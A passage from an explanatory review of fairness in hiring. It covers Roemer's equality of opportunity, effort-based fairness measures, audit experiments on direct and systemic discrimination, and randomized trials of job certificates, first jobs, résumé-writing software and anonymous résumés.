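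The measure that Heidari and colleagues recommend in practice omits the ranks. It averages outcomes within each group, then looks at the group with the lowest average. Roemer lists this as an acceptable alternative to his own formula, but the two can favor different policies. In the example below, half of each type has a low rank and half has a high rank. Each cell gives the outcome for the disadvantaged type first.

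| | Low rank | High rank | Average of the worst outcomes | Worst of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 1 and 4 | 9 and 6 | (1 + 6)/2 = 3.5 | 5 |
| Policy 2 | 3 and 5 | 5 and 7 | (3 + 5)/2 = 4 | 4 |

Policy 2 ranks higher by Roemer's formula, but Policy 1 ranks higher by group averages. Under Policy 1, both types average 5, although disadvantaged people at the low rank get only 1.

Heidari and colleagues tried their measure on data from 1,994 American communities, with a model that predicted violent crime. A more conventional fairness constraint quickly removed the gap in errors between mostly white and mostly minority communities, but it left the disadvantaged group with much lower average utility than the researchers' method did. Because the researchers made up the utilities for the illustration, the experiment shows that the choice of measure can matter a lot, but not whether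 it does in policing.

### Whether equal ranks mean equal effort

Jenkins doubts that people at the same rank in different types have done the same thing. Two students might both rank near the bottom of their types, one at a top private school and the other in a town with high unemployment and crime. The private school student may just be idle. The other may be unusually sensitive to how poor the prospects are, and may see no reason to try when the best they can expect is a mediocre result. Most students in that town do better, but Jenkins thinks it wrong to infer that this one simply chose to try less.

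Ranks within a type have a similar problem. One of Roemer's examples compares Black male steelworkers who smoke with white female professors who smoke. Jenkins imagines a sociable steelworker who spends his evenings among heavy smokers and limits himself to a couple of cigarettes, and a colleague who prefers to go home alone and smokes none. The colleague gets the better rank even though he had no temptation to resist.

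Chance events also matter, as when a child happens to see the astronomer Carl Sagan on television and develops a passion for science. An analyst could treat this as a circumstance, but Jenkins points out that doing so for every such event would leave each type with one member. In hiring, if chance events are not treated as circumstances, an applicant whose cousin happened to own a practice book for the test would seem to have tried harder than Ana.

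Jenkins also discusses an objection by the philosopher Mathias Risse, who argues that a person's rank depends on what other people in the type do, which the person can't control. Roemer replied that people still control their own effort and can use it to reach any position in the type. This is a good reply when the type is large, but an employer may have only a few applicants from each type. If Ana is one of seven minority applicants with scores from 1 to 7, she does at least as well as 71 percent of them. If two more apply and both score 7, the figure falls to 56 percent, although nothing about Ana has changed. Few employers have the information they would need here, which is how scores are distributed among all people in Ana's circumstances.

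Roemer (2024), in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, replies that examples like these depend on holding social science to the standards of ideal theory. Policy makers want to get things approximately right, and every model leaves something out. This seems a fair answer for school budgets, where errors about individual students partly cancel out, but it is weaker for hiring. If an employer mistakes another applicant's luck for effort and rejects Ana, the harm from that error falls entirely on her.

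### Which circumstances define a type

The number of types grows quickly with the number of circumstances. Roemer's example uses three circumstances with two values each (sex, race, and urban or rural background) and two with four values each (family income and IQ), which makes 2³ × 4² = 128 types. In a population of about a million, each type has around 8,000 members on average, enough to rank people reliably. Sweden's population registry allows more than a thousand types, but Roemer says few countries have data nearly as good.

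Any circumstance missing from the list counts as effort, so Roemer treats the usual estimates of how much income inequality comes from circumstances as lower bounds. An omission can also reverse the ranking of two people. In the earlier case, Ana's 5 points are 4 of talent and 1 of practice, and Ben's 3 points are 1 of talent and 2 of practice. Ana ranks above Ben when types are defined by access alone. But if talent is also a circumstance, and people in every type practice for 1, 2 or 3 units, Ana is at the bottom of her new type and Ben is in the middle of his.

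Roemer thinks a society should decide where the list of circumstances ends by using its own view of what people are responsible for, together with a causal theory of how each circumstance affects the outcome. He doesn't think science alone can settle this. He once refused a collaborator's proposal to include brain scans. He argues that every action has an associated brain state, so we can't determine whether a person was responsible by finding that state.

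In Roemer's view, if people become responsible for their actions at 16, everything they did before then is a circumstance. An employer who followed this strictly would compare Ana only with people who had the same record at 16, and would not count her earlier schoolwork as effort. Roemer accepts that this could leave people responsible for little of what they achieve, but he would give children a much better start rather than lower the age.

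Roemer also limits where equal opportunity should count. He would consider both merit and opportunity in medical school admissions, but only merit in the exams that license surgeons, because patients depend on the result immediately. If admitting more disadvantaged students made surgery worse, he would conclude that the remedy has to begin earlier. By the same reasoning, Ana's rank should count for more in a trainee program than in a job where customers rely on her from the first week.

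### How much education each group needs

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness through Equality of Effort*, ask how much education, or some other legitimate qualification, each group needs to reach a given chance of success. Let Y_G(e) be the outcome for group G if we set everyone's education to level e, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The minimum level for a chance of γ is

Ψ_G(γ) = min{e : E[Y_G(e)] ≥ γ}.

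*Equality of effort* requires this minimum to be the same for both groups. To test it for one woman, Huang and colleagues find people with similar records and compare the men's minimum with the women's. Her remaining effort is the minimum level minus her current level. This is an interventional quantity, unlike required effort in the backtracking models.

Estimating it requires the strong assumptions that no unrecorded factor affects both education and the outcome, and that the analyst has all the information the decision maker used. Huang and colleagues also assume that more education never lowers the chance of success. They count each step up in education as effort without considering what it costs, so a degree counts the same for someone with rich parents as for someone who has to borrow.

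They applied the definition to the Adult data, with income as the outcome and education divided into five levels. The table gives their causal model's estimates of the chance of a high income at the top three education levels.

| Education | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 11th grade to high school diploma | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Some college or an associate degree | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 0.86 | 0.71 |

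For a chance of 0.7, men need some college and women need a bachelor's degree, a gap of one level. Because the categories are broad, a small change in the target can change the gap by a whole level, from one level at 0.45 to two at 0.48. At 0.8, men need a bachelor's degree and women can't reach the target.

The results also depend on the estimation method. For women with at least a bachelor's degree, the estimated chance is 0.49 with a weighting method, 0.71 with the causal model and 0.81 with regression. With the weighting method, women's estimated chance is below 0.7 at every level of education. Huang and colleagues describe the three methods as generally consistent, and in all three, men have better estimated chances than women at every level.

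The analysis also leaves out occupation, so some of the gap may arise because men and women with the same education do different jobs. That may still be unfair, but it is different from an employer demanding more education from women for the same job. Income also reflects the decisions of many employers and of the workers themselves, so the result is not evidence about any particular hiring rule.

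The hiring rule used by Ana's employer fails if the analyst defines effort as T, as in the backtracking test, but passes if effort means the score, because everyone needs a 6.

*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* builds a similar idea into the training of a credit model. It defines effort as the easiest set of changes that would get a rejected applicant approved, and it can account for how one change affects other features. In data on 9,195 American mortgages from 2018, all of which lenders had approved, women and men repaid at almost identical rates. Yet women whom the model rejected needed more effort on average than men it rejected, even when the model satisfied standard tests of equal treatment. Penalizing this gap during training cut it by more than half, with modest changes in predictions. According to the study, an effort gap alone isn't evidence of unfairness, since one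 group may be further from approval for reasons that affect repayment.

### Effort already spent

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Effort-aware Fairness*, start from two people with identical CVs, one of whom had to work much harder to get there. Measures of what someone would still have to do can't distinguish them. Nguyen and colleagues instead estimate past effort from how a person's record has changed and how disadvantaged the person was early in life. They take the idea from a philosophical account of effort as a force that overcomes resistance, and they borrow the formula from Newton's second law, in which force equals mass times acceleration:

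E = m × σ(A), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here m is early disadvantage, such as childhood poverty, and A is the average acceleration of the person's cumulative record. The function σ turns A into a number between 0 and 1. A falling record makes A negative, and without σ, greater disadvantage would then lower the person's effort score.

Their example is someone who earns $60,000, $90,000 and $100,000 in successive years. The raises shrink from $30,000 to $10,000, so the acceleration of annual income is −$20,000, which would suggest negative effort. They therefore use cumulative income, which is $60,000, $150,000 and $250,000. It grows by $90,000 and then by $100,000, an acceleration of $10,000.

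This avoids the negative number, but the acceleration of cumulative income is just the latest change in annual income, so the raise from $60,000 to $90,000 no longer affects A. Someone who earned $90,000 in the first year and the same afterwards would get an identical A. With four years of data, the formula likewise ignores the first year.

The disadvantage term has a more serious problem in practice. Nguyen and colleagues applied the formula to survey data from 704 American households. The data had no information about childhood, so they used race as a proxy, which they called imperfect, and made m proportional to each racial group's child poverty rate. The rates were 13 percent for white children and 39 percent for Black children, so m is one third for white respondents and 1 for Black respondents. A white respondent's score cannot exceed 0.33, however fast the household's income rises,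 while a Black respondent whose income doesn't change gets 0.5. A Black respondent who grew up rich and had no change in income would therefore outrank a white respondent who grew up poor and doubled the household's income.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment with 149 American participants, all with a bachelor's degree. Each participant saw pairs of records showing either defendants' arrests or households' incomes over four years. The two records in a pair had similar or different trajectories and similar or different totals. Participants rated how much the two people differed in trajectory, in total and overall. They also gave each person the score they considered fair for the risk of committing a violent crime or failing to pay a credit card balance.

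| Records | Judgment | Correlation with difference in trajectory | Correlation with difference in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests | Overall difference | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Arrests | Difference in risk scores | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Income | Overall difference | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Income | Difference in risk scores | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Trajectory had the stronger correlation in every row, by much more than chance would explain. This is good evidence that people consider trends when they compare records, but weaker evidence about effort, because a rising income may also suggest that a household will be able to pay its bills, whether or not anyone worked harder. Participants also rated trajectory and total just before giving the overall rating, which may have made both more prominent than usual.

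The experiment did not test the disadvantage term, so it does not support multiplying by m. It also used records of arrests and household income, not job applications. An employer might reasonably respond differently to an improving work history, especially if the improvement came from a lucky promotion.

### The same applicants under each measure

To compare the measures, suppose that over the last three years Ana scored 5 each year, Cara scored 7 each year, and Ben scored 3, 3 and then 5. Let m be 1 for Ana and 0.6 for Ben and Cara. The employer still requires a 6, and the middle column uses T as the measure of effort.

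| | Rank within type | T still needed for an offer | Effort already spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5th of 7 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 3rd of 7 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Cara | 5th of 7 | 0 | 0.30 |

Ana and Cara tie on rank, and Ben comes last. Cara is ahead on the effort still needed, and the other two tie. Ben comes first on the effort already spent because his score has just risen, though Ana would overtake him if his m were below about 0.57. Cara comes last on that measure because her score has not improved, even though she would do the job best if access built skill.

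## Audit experiments on experience, references and contacts

In Ana's example, some people have better access to resources than others, and none of the models explain why. Experiments can explain part of this difference by showing how employers, referees and professional contacts treat people who differ only in the group they belong to.

The usual tool is the *audit experiment*, in which researchers present evaluators with fictitious applicants who differ in randomly assigned features. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) answered 9,220 American job advertisements aimed at people who had just finished college, with 36,880 applications in all. In management occupations, employers called back Black men, Black women, white women and Hispanic men 28 to 43 percent less often than otherwise identical white men.

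### What equal résumés leave out

An audit measures *direct discrimination*, which is worse treatment because of group membership with all else equal. To keep all else equal, the researchers write the qualifications themselves. Suppose they audit Ana's employer with pairs of applicants who have the same score but belong to different groups. The employer looks only at the score, so it gives both members of a pair the same answer, and the audit correctly finds no direct discrimination. The result would be the same whether real majority applicants owed their higher scores to talent, better schools or a biased examiner, because the audit doesn't use real applicants' scores.

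*Systemic discrimination* works through features that earlier unequal treatment has shaped. If a biased examiner marked Ana down, an unbiased employer who trusts her score still passes on the examiner's bias. Economists call such a score a "bad control" because holding it fixed hides the discrimination that affected it.

An audit can find discrimination against one group when the overall disparity is against another. In an invented example from Bohren and colleagues, a nurse records patients' family histories of cancer and uses more serious language for white patients. The doctor partly corrects for this, and so recommends screening slightly less often for a white patient than for a Black patient with the same file. An audit that compares patients with identical files therefore finds discrimination against white patients. But the correction is too small to offset the nurse's language, so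 an audit that compares patients who told the nurse the same things finds discrimination against Black patients.

### Splitting a gap into two parts

Bohren and colleagues treat a labor market as a network of decisions, each of which can change what other evaluators see. The researcher picks a final decision, chooses which other decisions to include, and compares people who were equally qualified before any of those decisions were made.

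Take the case where the other decisions come first. Let p₁(s) and p₀(s) be the shares of majority and minority applicants who reach the final employer with record s, and let h₁(s) and h₀(s) be their chances of a callback with that record. *Total discrimination* is the difference between the groups' average chances:

Σ p₁(s)h₁(s) − Σ p₀(s)h₀(s).

This equals

Σ p₁(s)[h₁(s) − h₀(s)] + Σ [p₁(s) − p₀(s)]h₀(s).

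The first sum is average direct discrimination, the gap between people with the same record. The second is systemic discrimination, the gap that would remain if the employer treated everyone the way it treats minority applicants. We could instead weight the first sum by p₀ and use h₁ in the second, which might change the split between the two sums but not their total.

The result also depends on how far back the researcher goes in counting decisions that affected the applicants. If the researcher includes no earlier decisions, total discrimination equals direct discrimination. If the researcher includes all of them and assumes the groups did not differ beforehand, the whole raw gap counts as discrimination.

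### An illustration with two employers

In this invented example, 100 majority and 100 minority applicants, all equally able, look for a first job. A biased employer hires 60 of the majority applicants and 30 of the minority applicants. All 200 later apply to a second employer, who ignores group membership and calls back 50 percent of applicants with experience and 20 percent of those without.

| | Majority | Minority |
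|---|---|---|
| Applicants with experience | 60 | 30 |
| Callbacks among them | 30 | 15 |
| Applicants without experience | 40 | 70 |
| Callbacks among them | 8 | 14 |
| All callbacks | 38 | 29 |

The second employer treats equal résumés equally, so an ordinary audit would detect no discrimination. Yet majority applicants get nine more callbacks per hundred than minority applicants. This entire difference is systemic discrimination, and it equals the 30-point gap in experience between the groups multiplied by the 30-point increase in callback rate that experience brings. If the second employer gave experience no weight, the first employer's bias would not affect the second employer's callbacks.

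To cancel the bias without changing anything else, the second employer would have to call back about 33 percent of the inexperienced minority applicants. An audit would then report discrimination against the majority.

Researchers therefore can't just add up the results of separate audits. They also need to know how the outcome of one round changes the record that the next employer sees, and how much that change affects the employer's decision. Bohren and colleagues designed the *iterated audit* to measure both. In its constructive version, researchers estimate each link separately and combine the estimates. In its experimental version, they give applicants the records that earlier discrimination would have produced and see how evaluators respond.

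### Missing the first job

Bohren and colleagues published two field experiments of this kind in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. According to the article's October 2024 draft, the first used the constructive version to study entry-level sales jobs at five large automotive companies, including AutoZone and AutoNation. The jobs required at most a high school diploma. Each store received four résumés with distinctively white or Black names. Two of the four listed one earlier job, lasting six months to two years, at another automotive firm nearby. The analysis covers 1,001 observations.

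| Callback rate | White names | Black names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
| One earlier job | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

Among applicants with no work experience, those with white names got almost twice as many callbacks as those with Black names. Having had one job removed about two thirds of the gap, but Black applicants first had to get that job while they had no experience, which was when employers discriminated most.

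A model by Braun and colleagues would fit this pattern. In it, discrimination increases with the share of a hiring decision that depends on subjective judgment rather than on facts an employer can verify. An earlier job in the same trade is fairly easy to verify.

Not every callback leads to a job offer, so Bohren and colleagues also surveyed 107 hiring managers in the industry. The managers estimated that 55 percent of callbacks to inexperienced applicants lead to an offer, compared with 71 percent for experienced ones, with little difference by race. Because the harm from one rejection depends on how many other employers a person can try, the researchers then counted entry-level openings in each city and found a median of eight.

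A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a person without experience applies to every opening, and each employer decides independently. The reported rates then give these chances of getting a first job:

| Openings | White applicants | Black applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 7% | 7 points |
| 8 | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| 40 | Almost 100% | 95% | 5 points |

The racial gap in experience is largest at intermediate numbers of openings, because few people of either race get experience when there is one opening and nearly everyone does when there are 40. Bohren and colleagues find that systemic discrimination also matters most in this middle range, and they suggest focusing efforts to reduce bias in first jobs on places that fall within it. At the median number of openings, they estimate that measuring only direct discrimination misses nearly half of total discrimination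 in the second round.

That estimate is less certain than the callback rates behind it. Experience helped Black applicants more than white ones, so the estimate depends on the order of the decomposition. In the simplified version with eight openings, white applicants get 7 more offers per 100 second-round applications. Systemic discrimination accounts for 3 of these if we value experience at what it adds for Black applicants, and 2 if we use what it adds for white applicants. The narrowing of the racial gap is also imprecise. It is 8.3 points after adjusting for city, with a standard error of 4.4, which is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

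The researchers chose this industry because an earlier audit found its largest racial gap there, so the effect sizes probably don't apply to the average employer. The mechanism could still operate wherever employers discriminate against beginners and reward experience.

### When evaluators know about the bias

An employer who learns why an applicant lacks experience could make allowances. Bohren and colleagues tested whether employers do so in a different iterated audit, which appeared in their 2023 draft, but the published article replaced it with two field experiments. *Systemic Discrimination Iterated Audit* (Imas 2023) lists 208 hiring managers, who each rated four résumés. Some résumés with Black names had as much entry-level experience as those with white names. Others had less, in line with the hiring gap that the sociologist Devah Pager found in an earlier audit.

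The managers knew about Pager's findings and how the differences in experience had arisen. They rated Black applicants with equal experience about the same as white applicants, but rated those with less experience about a fifth of a standard deviation lower. Bohren and colleagues think people tend to credit a good record to ability or effort even when they know circumstances helped produce it.

A manager could still defend these ratings, because someone who missed a year of work through no fault of their own has missed whatever that year would have taught them. This defense would not apply to a second experiment from the same draft, in which researchers randomly assigned workers to two groups and inflated or deflated the performance signal according to the group. One set of participants saw the signal and predicted each worker's performance, and another set saw only those predictions. Everyone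 knew about the bias, and accurate predictions earned money. The first set corrected for only part of the bias, and the second made no statistically significant correction.

### Letters written from the same résumé

Ordinary audits find much less evidence of direct sex discrimination. *Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) combined 37 American audits from 1990 to 2022, covering 243,202 fictitious applications. It found no statistically significant discrimination overall, although the results varied a lot by occupation. The audits gave male and female applicants the same qualifications, so they could not show whether the people who supply those qualifications treat men and women alike.

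Studies of real recommendation letters suggest that the letters differ by candidates' gender and by race or ethnicity. *Demographic Differences in Letters of Recommendation for Economics Ph.D. Students* (Hirtle and Kovner, 2024) examines letters for more than 2,200 economics and finance graduates. Letters for women and for Black or Hispanic candidates were weaker in some respects, and letters for Asian candidates were notably less positive overall. *Gender Views, Beliefs and Recommendations in Hiring* (Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues) finds that women in the job market for academic economists got fewer letters that stressed ability and more that stressed hard work.

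But real candidates have different records, so letters alone can't show how a referee would have described the same person with a different name. In their second field experiment, Bohren and colleagues solved this by having a large language model write the letters. They gave it résumés for science and engineering jobs that were identical except for a male or female name. One letter called a man "a self-driven, highly capable professional", while another called a woman "a diligent professional with strong communication skills". Earlier work had found similar differences in letters by human referees.

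The researchers then made three sets of applications.

| Set | Name on the application | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| A | Male | Written for a man |
| B | Female | Written for a man, with the name and pronouns changed |
| C | Female | Written for a woman |

They recruited 296 hiring managers looking for staff in these fields. Each manager rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they were to recommend each of four fictitious candidates for the next stage, and estimated an hourly wage for each. The managers had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers used their ratings to match them with real job seekers who had similar attributes.

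| Comparison | Hiring likelihood | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| Total discrimination (A minus C) | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Direct discrimination (A minus B) | Small, not significant | Slightly favors women, not significant |
| Systemic discrimination (B minus C) | 0.27 | 0.43 |

The numbers are in standard deviations. An ordinary audit would have compared only A and B and found almost no difference. In the comparison of A and C, the managers assigned men a 21 percent higher wage.

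It is unclear which words caused the gap. The researchers scored the letters for language about ability, leadership, standing out and acting independently, but adjusting for these scores removed almost none of the gap. So an employer could not expect to close it by giving referees a list of words to avoid.

The experiment is strong evidence that the wording of letters can affect hiring managers, but the size of the effect depends on how closely the model's letters resemble the ones managers usually receive. Hochleitner and colleagues provide some support from recommendations written by people. In two experiments, one with academic economists and one with college-educated participants, they confirmed that recommendations differ by gender and affect recruitment.

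### Who accepts a connection request

Contacts can provide information about jobs and careers, but people first have to agree to become contacts. Evsyukova, Rusche and Mill (2025), in *LinkedOut?*, studied this with more than 400 fictitious LinkedIn profiles. In the first stage, the profiles sent connection requests to users across the United States. Only the AI-generated photographs signaled race. Users were 13 percent less likely to accept a request from a Black profile. The users' CVs showed that this discrimination was widespread across social groups.

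In the second stage, the researchers gave Black and white profiles the same networks and used each profile to ask its contacts for career advice. They found no evidence that the contacts discriminated directly. But they estimated that with the networks the profiles would really have had, which differed in size and composition, Black profiles would have received substantially fewer replies.

To illustrate the effect of network size alone, suppose that 30 of every 100 people accept a white profile's request, 26 accept a Black profile's, and a third of either profile's contacts answer questions. The white profile gets 10 replies and the Black profile about 9. An audit of the second stage would miss this gap for the same reason that it would miss the bias against inexperienced applicants in the two-employer example.

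The people who gave advice in the second stage were already contacts, so the result does not show how strangers would respond. The experiment shows that people who are presented equally can end up with unequal access to advice. Since getting a reply is not the same as getting a job, the experiment does not show how many job offers they lose as a result.

Training people to give fair advice will do little if the problem is mainly who gets into a network. In a University of Mannheim press release, Mill instead suggests networking events, lunches with randomly chosen colleagues and random seating at conferences, which bring together people who might not have chosen each other.

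### Whether people also lose skill

Bohren and colleagues call systemic discrimination *informational* if earlier decisions changed only the signals that evaluators see, and *technological* if those decisions changed how well people can do the job. The first is close to a measurement difference and the second to a skill difference. The gap between letters B and C is informational by design, because both sets of letters describe the same résumés.

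The field experiment cannot show why employers might prefer applicants with experience. They may value work in an auto parts store because it teaches useful skills, or because it shows that another employer thought the person worth hiring. Either reason would produce the same callbacks. The experiment also cannot measure what the job would have taught the applicants, because they are fictitious. Researchers can measure that only with real workers, for example by giving some job seekers a first job at random.

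The gap in the two-employer example is nine callbacks whether the second employer is rejecting minority applicants who are as good as the people it calls back or the first job made the experienced applicants better.

Lab experiments can separate these possibilities because the researchers observe performance. Chicago Booth's *We've Been Underestimating Discrimination* describes one in which men and women performed equally well on the tasks, but recruiters recommended much higher wages for men. Hiring managers who saw those recommendations then offered men 94 percent more than women. Among workers with the same recommendation, the gap was 41 percent. More than half of the 94 percent gap therefore came from the recruiters' biased recommendations.

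Missing a chance to prove their ability can also hurt workers who lose no skill as a result. In another lab experiment from the 2024 draft, 501 hiring managers saw a worker's test score only if a recruiter had chosen that worker, and recruiters chose men more often. Among high scorers, managers hired men 24 percentage points more often than women. Direct discrimination accounted for 15 of those points, and the rest was systemic. Among low scorers, the total gap was only 3 points and not statistically significant, partly because hiding a low score helps the worker. If employers would have learned how able Ana is from her first job, missing that job would hurt her more than it would hurt a weaker applicant.

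Discrimination can also lower performance. In an experiment from the 2023 draft, participants chose how hard to work for two companies at once. Members of one group knew that one company would pay them less for the same effort, and they worked less hard. The other company paid everyone by the same rule, but they earned less there too because they had produced less.

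## Experiments that change job seekers' resources or what employers see

Several research teams have used real job seekers instead of fictitious applicants and randomly chosen who gets a resource. Because the choice is random, recipients and non-recipients have equal talent and practice on average. If employers then hire recipients more often, their view of applicants must have depended partly on access to the resource.

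That result alone doesn't show whether the resource improved job seekers' skills or only the evidence of those skills. To find out, researchers need to vary what employers see while keeping what job seekers learn the same, or track how the new hires perform on the job.

### A first job

In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2013) ran an experiment on oDesk, an online marketplace for remote work where employers must publicly rate workers from 1 to 5 when a job ends. She advertised ten-hour jobs copying census records into a spreadsheet, and 3,767 data-entry workers applied, offering to work for $3 an hour or less. She hired 952 of them at random and rated their work. Half could get only a brief, uninformative comment with their rating. The other half got a detailed comment on their speed, accuracy and punctuality if they scored at least 4.

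In a hiring experiment on oDesk, some workers were given a job and others were not. Among workers who had never had a job on the site, 30 percent of those hired and given at most a brief comment on their work found work there in the next two months, compared with 12 percent of those not hired. Average earnings were about $27 in the first group and $10 in the second. For experienced workers, the job with a brief comment made no significant difference, but eligibility for a detailed comment raised average earnings from $101 to $187.

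These workers probably gained very little skill, because they worked for 7.6 hours on average and Pallais gave them no training. Other employers could see right away that she had hired someone, but the rating appeared nine to 11 days later. In the week when only the hire was visible, her workers were no more likely than the control group to get other jobs, but they were more likely to in the week after the ratings appeared. The benefit of the detailed comments can't have come from skill either, since everyone did the same task.

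Better evidence lowered some workers' earnings. Among workers rated 4 or 5, revealing a missed deadline reduced earnings over the next two months by $35 on average, while revealing a met deadline raised them by $24.

Pallais tracked jobs and pay but not performance in later jobs. The total earnings gain grew from about $20 after two months to $66 after six. If her ratings had been too generous, the benefit should have faded as other employers found out.

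Pallais argues that employers had passed over people who were worth hiring because the first employer pays for the trial, while the worker gets the benefit. Suppose a novice is equally likely to have an ability of 2 or 10, and that explaining and supervising a job costs any employer 7. The novice's expected ability is 6, so the first employer expects to lose 1. If the trial reveals an ability of 10, the worker's next job produces a surplus of 3, which the worker receives in wages because employers compete to hire them. This happens half the time, so a trial costs 1 and brings in 1.5 on average. The trial is worth doing overall, but the first employer doesn't receive the 1.5, and oDesk doesn't let workers pay employers to hire them.

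Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025), in *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets*, report that few novices offer to work for less. Their survey suggests this is because novices think employers take a low wage as a sign of low quality, and because novices are unsure of their own ability.

In this example, an employer who rejects the novice has interpreted the evidence correctly. But two novices who both have an ability of 10 will have very different records if only one has had a trial. An employer can't correct this measurement difference by reading the records more carefully.

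### Certificates of tested skills

People with no work history can still take a test. Carranza, Garlick and colleagues (2022), in *Job Search and Hiring with Limited Information about Workseekers' Skills*, studied 6,891 young job seekers in Johannesburg, nearly all of them Black. Almost all had finished secondary school, but only 9 percent had ever held a long-term job, and local firms say school grades reveal little about skills. Harambee, a social enterprise that helps young people find work, tested all of them on communication, numeracy, concept formation, planning, focus and grit.

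The researchers randomly assigned each test day to one of three conditions, in which participants received a public certificate, a private certificate or nothing. Both certificates showed whether the person had scored in the top, middle or bottom third on each test. The public certificate also had the person's name and identity number and the logos of Harambee and the World Bank, and each person got 20 copies. The private certificate had no name or logo, so an employer had little reason to trust it.

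| | No certificate | Private certificate | Public certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on which people knew which third they were in | 39% | 51% | 55% |
| People looking mainly for jobs that value their best skill | 16% | 20% | 21% |
| Employed three to four months later | 31% | 32% | 36% |
| Weekly earnings, compared with no certificate | – | 16% higher | 34% higher |

Nobody got any training between the tests and the certificates, so the groups had the same skills on average. People who received the private certificate learned almost as much about themselves as those who received the public one and changed their job search by about as much, but the private certificate had no significant effect on employment. The extra jobs in the public group therefore probably came from what employers learned. The logos alone don't seem to explain the extra jobs, because another 254 people received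 certificates with the logos but no results, and their outcomes improved by only about a quarter as much. That improvement was not statistically significant.

It is less clear that the certificates helped employers find the "best" applicants. Of the people tested, 64 percent scored in the top third on at least one test and the bottom third on another. When Carranza and colleagues asked 69 businesses to rank applicants who each excelled at one skill, the businesses disagreed about which skill they wanted most. People with higher overall scores also didn't gain more employment. These results suggest that the certificates mainly helped match people with suitable jobs. If so, which of two people has more merit can depend on the job.

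Higher hourly pay in the public group is consistent with better matches, but the study has no data on job performance. The certificates helped most where other evidence was scarce. Their effect on employment was 7.6 percentage points larger for people whose backgrounds predicted a below-average chance of finding work than for everyone else.

### Help with writing a résumé

Unlike a certificate, help with writing adds no facts to an application. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, studied 480,948 people who joined an online labor market in June and July 2021. A random half wrote their résumés with software that underlined errors and suggested corrections but could not write text from a prompt. The main analysis covers the 194,700 people who completed a résumé and whose profiles the platform approved.

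The software reduced the rate of errors by 5 percent. The share of job seekers who found work in their first month rose from 3.09 to 3.34 percent, an increase of 8 percent. The job seekers didn't apply for more jobs, so the difference seems to come from how employers responded.

Correcting the spelling in a designer's résumé doesn't improve their designs, but it may hide information employers want. Wiles and colleagues compare two explanations of why employers prefer well-written résumés. On the "signaling view", good writing is evidence of ability or attention to detail, so help with writing would weaken that evidence and employers would be disappointed with some of the people they hired. On the "clarity view", good writing just makes it easier to see what an applicant can do.

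They favor the clarity view because employers seemed equally satisfied with both groups. In ratings that workers never saw, employers gave the control group an average of 8.63 out of 10 and the group with the software 8.56, a difference well within chance. Employers were also about equally likely to rehire people from either group.

This test is weaker than the size of the experiment suggests. Of every 108 people who found work with the software, about 100 would have found it anyway. If only the other 8 disappointed their employers, the average would barely move. Wiles and colleagues estimate the average rating of these extra hires with a formula that, using the reported averages, gives

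(1.08 × 8.556 − 8.633) / 0.08 ≈ 7.6.

That is a full point below the control group, though the estimate is so imprecise that the extra hires may have been just as good. Wiles and colleagues calculate that they could have detected a drop of 0.48 in the overall average. But 8 people in 108 could lower the average that much only if their ratings were about 6.5 points below everyone else's. The ratings therefore show no sign that employers were disappointed, but employers may still have been moderately disappointed with the extra hires.

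When a job involves writing, such as copywriting, a corrected résumé could mislead the employer about the applicant's ability. Wiles and colleagues had too few writers in their data to tell whether this happened.

### When software writes the application

Wiles and colleagues explain their results with a model in which able people can prove their ability by putting effort into a clear résumé, but less able people can't make themselves look able however hard they try. Software that corrects errors reduces the effort, so more of the able people write clear résumés. The experiment took place before ChatGPT existed, and software that writes a whole application could have a very different effect, because it might let less able people produce clear résumés too.

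Suppose 50 of 100 applicants have an ability of 10 and the other 50 have an ability of 4. Without software, half of the more able applicants write a clear résumé. The last row drops the model's assumption that less able people can't produce a convincing résumé.

| | Applicants with a convincing résumé | Their average ability | Average ability of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 25 able | 10 | 6 |
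| Software corrects errors | 40 able | 10 | 5 |
| Software makes anyone look able | 50 able, 50 less able | 7 | – |

With error correction, employers can identify another 15 able people. The 10 able people who still write unclear résumés are worse off, because employers now expect less of anyone with an unclear résumé. If software can make anyone look able, employers learn nothing from a good résumé and expect an ability of 7 from everyone, which hurts able applicants and helps the others.

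Real software probably falls between the last two rows, because it can help a capable person describe real experience or someone without much experience sound convincing. The published version of *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* recommends only "nongenerative" assistance to online platforms, meaning assistance that corrects text without composing it.

Employers may also mark applicants down for using AI. Wiles and colleagues cite a 2022 laboratory experiment by Weiss and colleagues in which employers judged job seekers less competent and less warm when they knew that AI had helped with the writing. Employers who don't know have to guess whether an applicant used AI, and some will guess wrong.

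If written applications become less informative, employers will presumably rely more on evidence that is harder to imitate, such as supervised tests, ratings from earlier jobs and recommendations from people they know. Cheap writing software lets more people submit well-written applications, but it could make a first job or a useful contact matter more, and access to those is unequal too.

### Résumés without names

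*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated a French trial that withheld information about applicants from employers. France passed a law in 2006 requiring anonymous job applications but never enforced it. In 2009 the government instead let firms volunteer to receive anonymous résumés through the public employment service.

*Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary by the research center J-PAL, describes a randomized trial open to firms with more than 50 employees. Of the firms invited, 1,005 (62 percent) took part. For each job, an employment agent picked out suitable applicants. A random draw then decided whether the firm would receive their résumés as usual or without names, addresses, photographs, ages, sexes, nationalities and family details.
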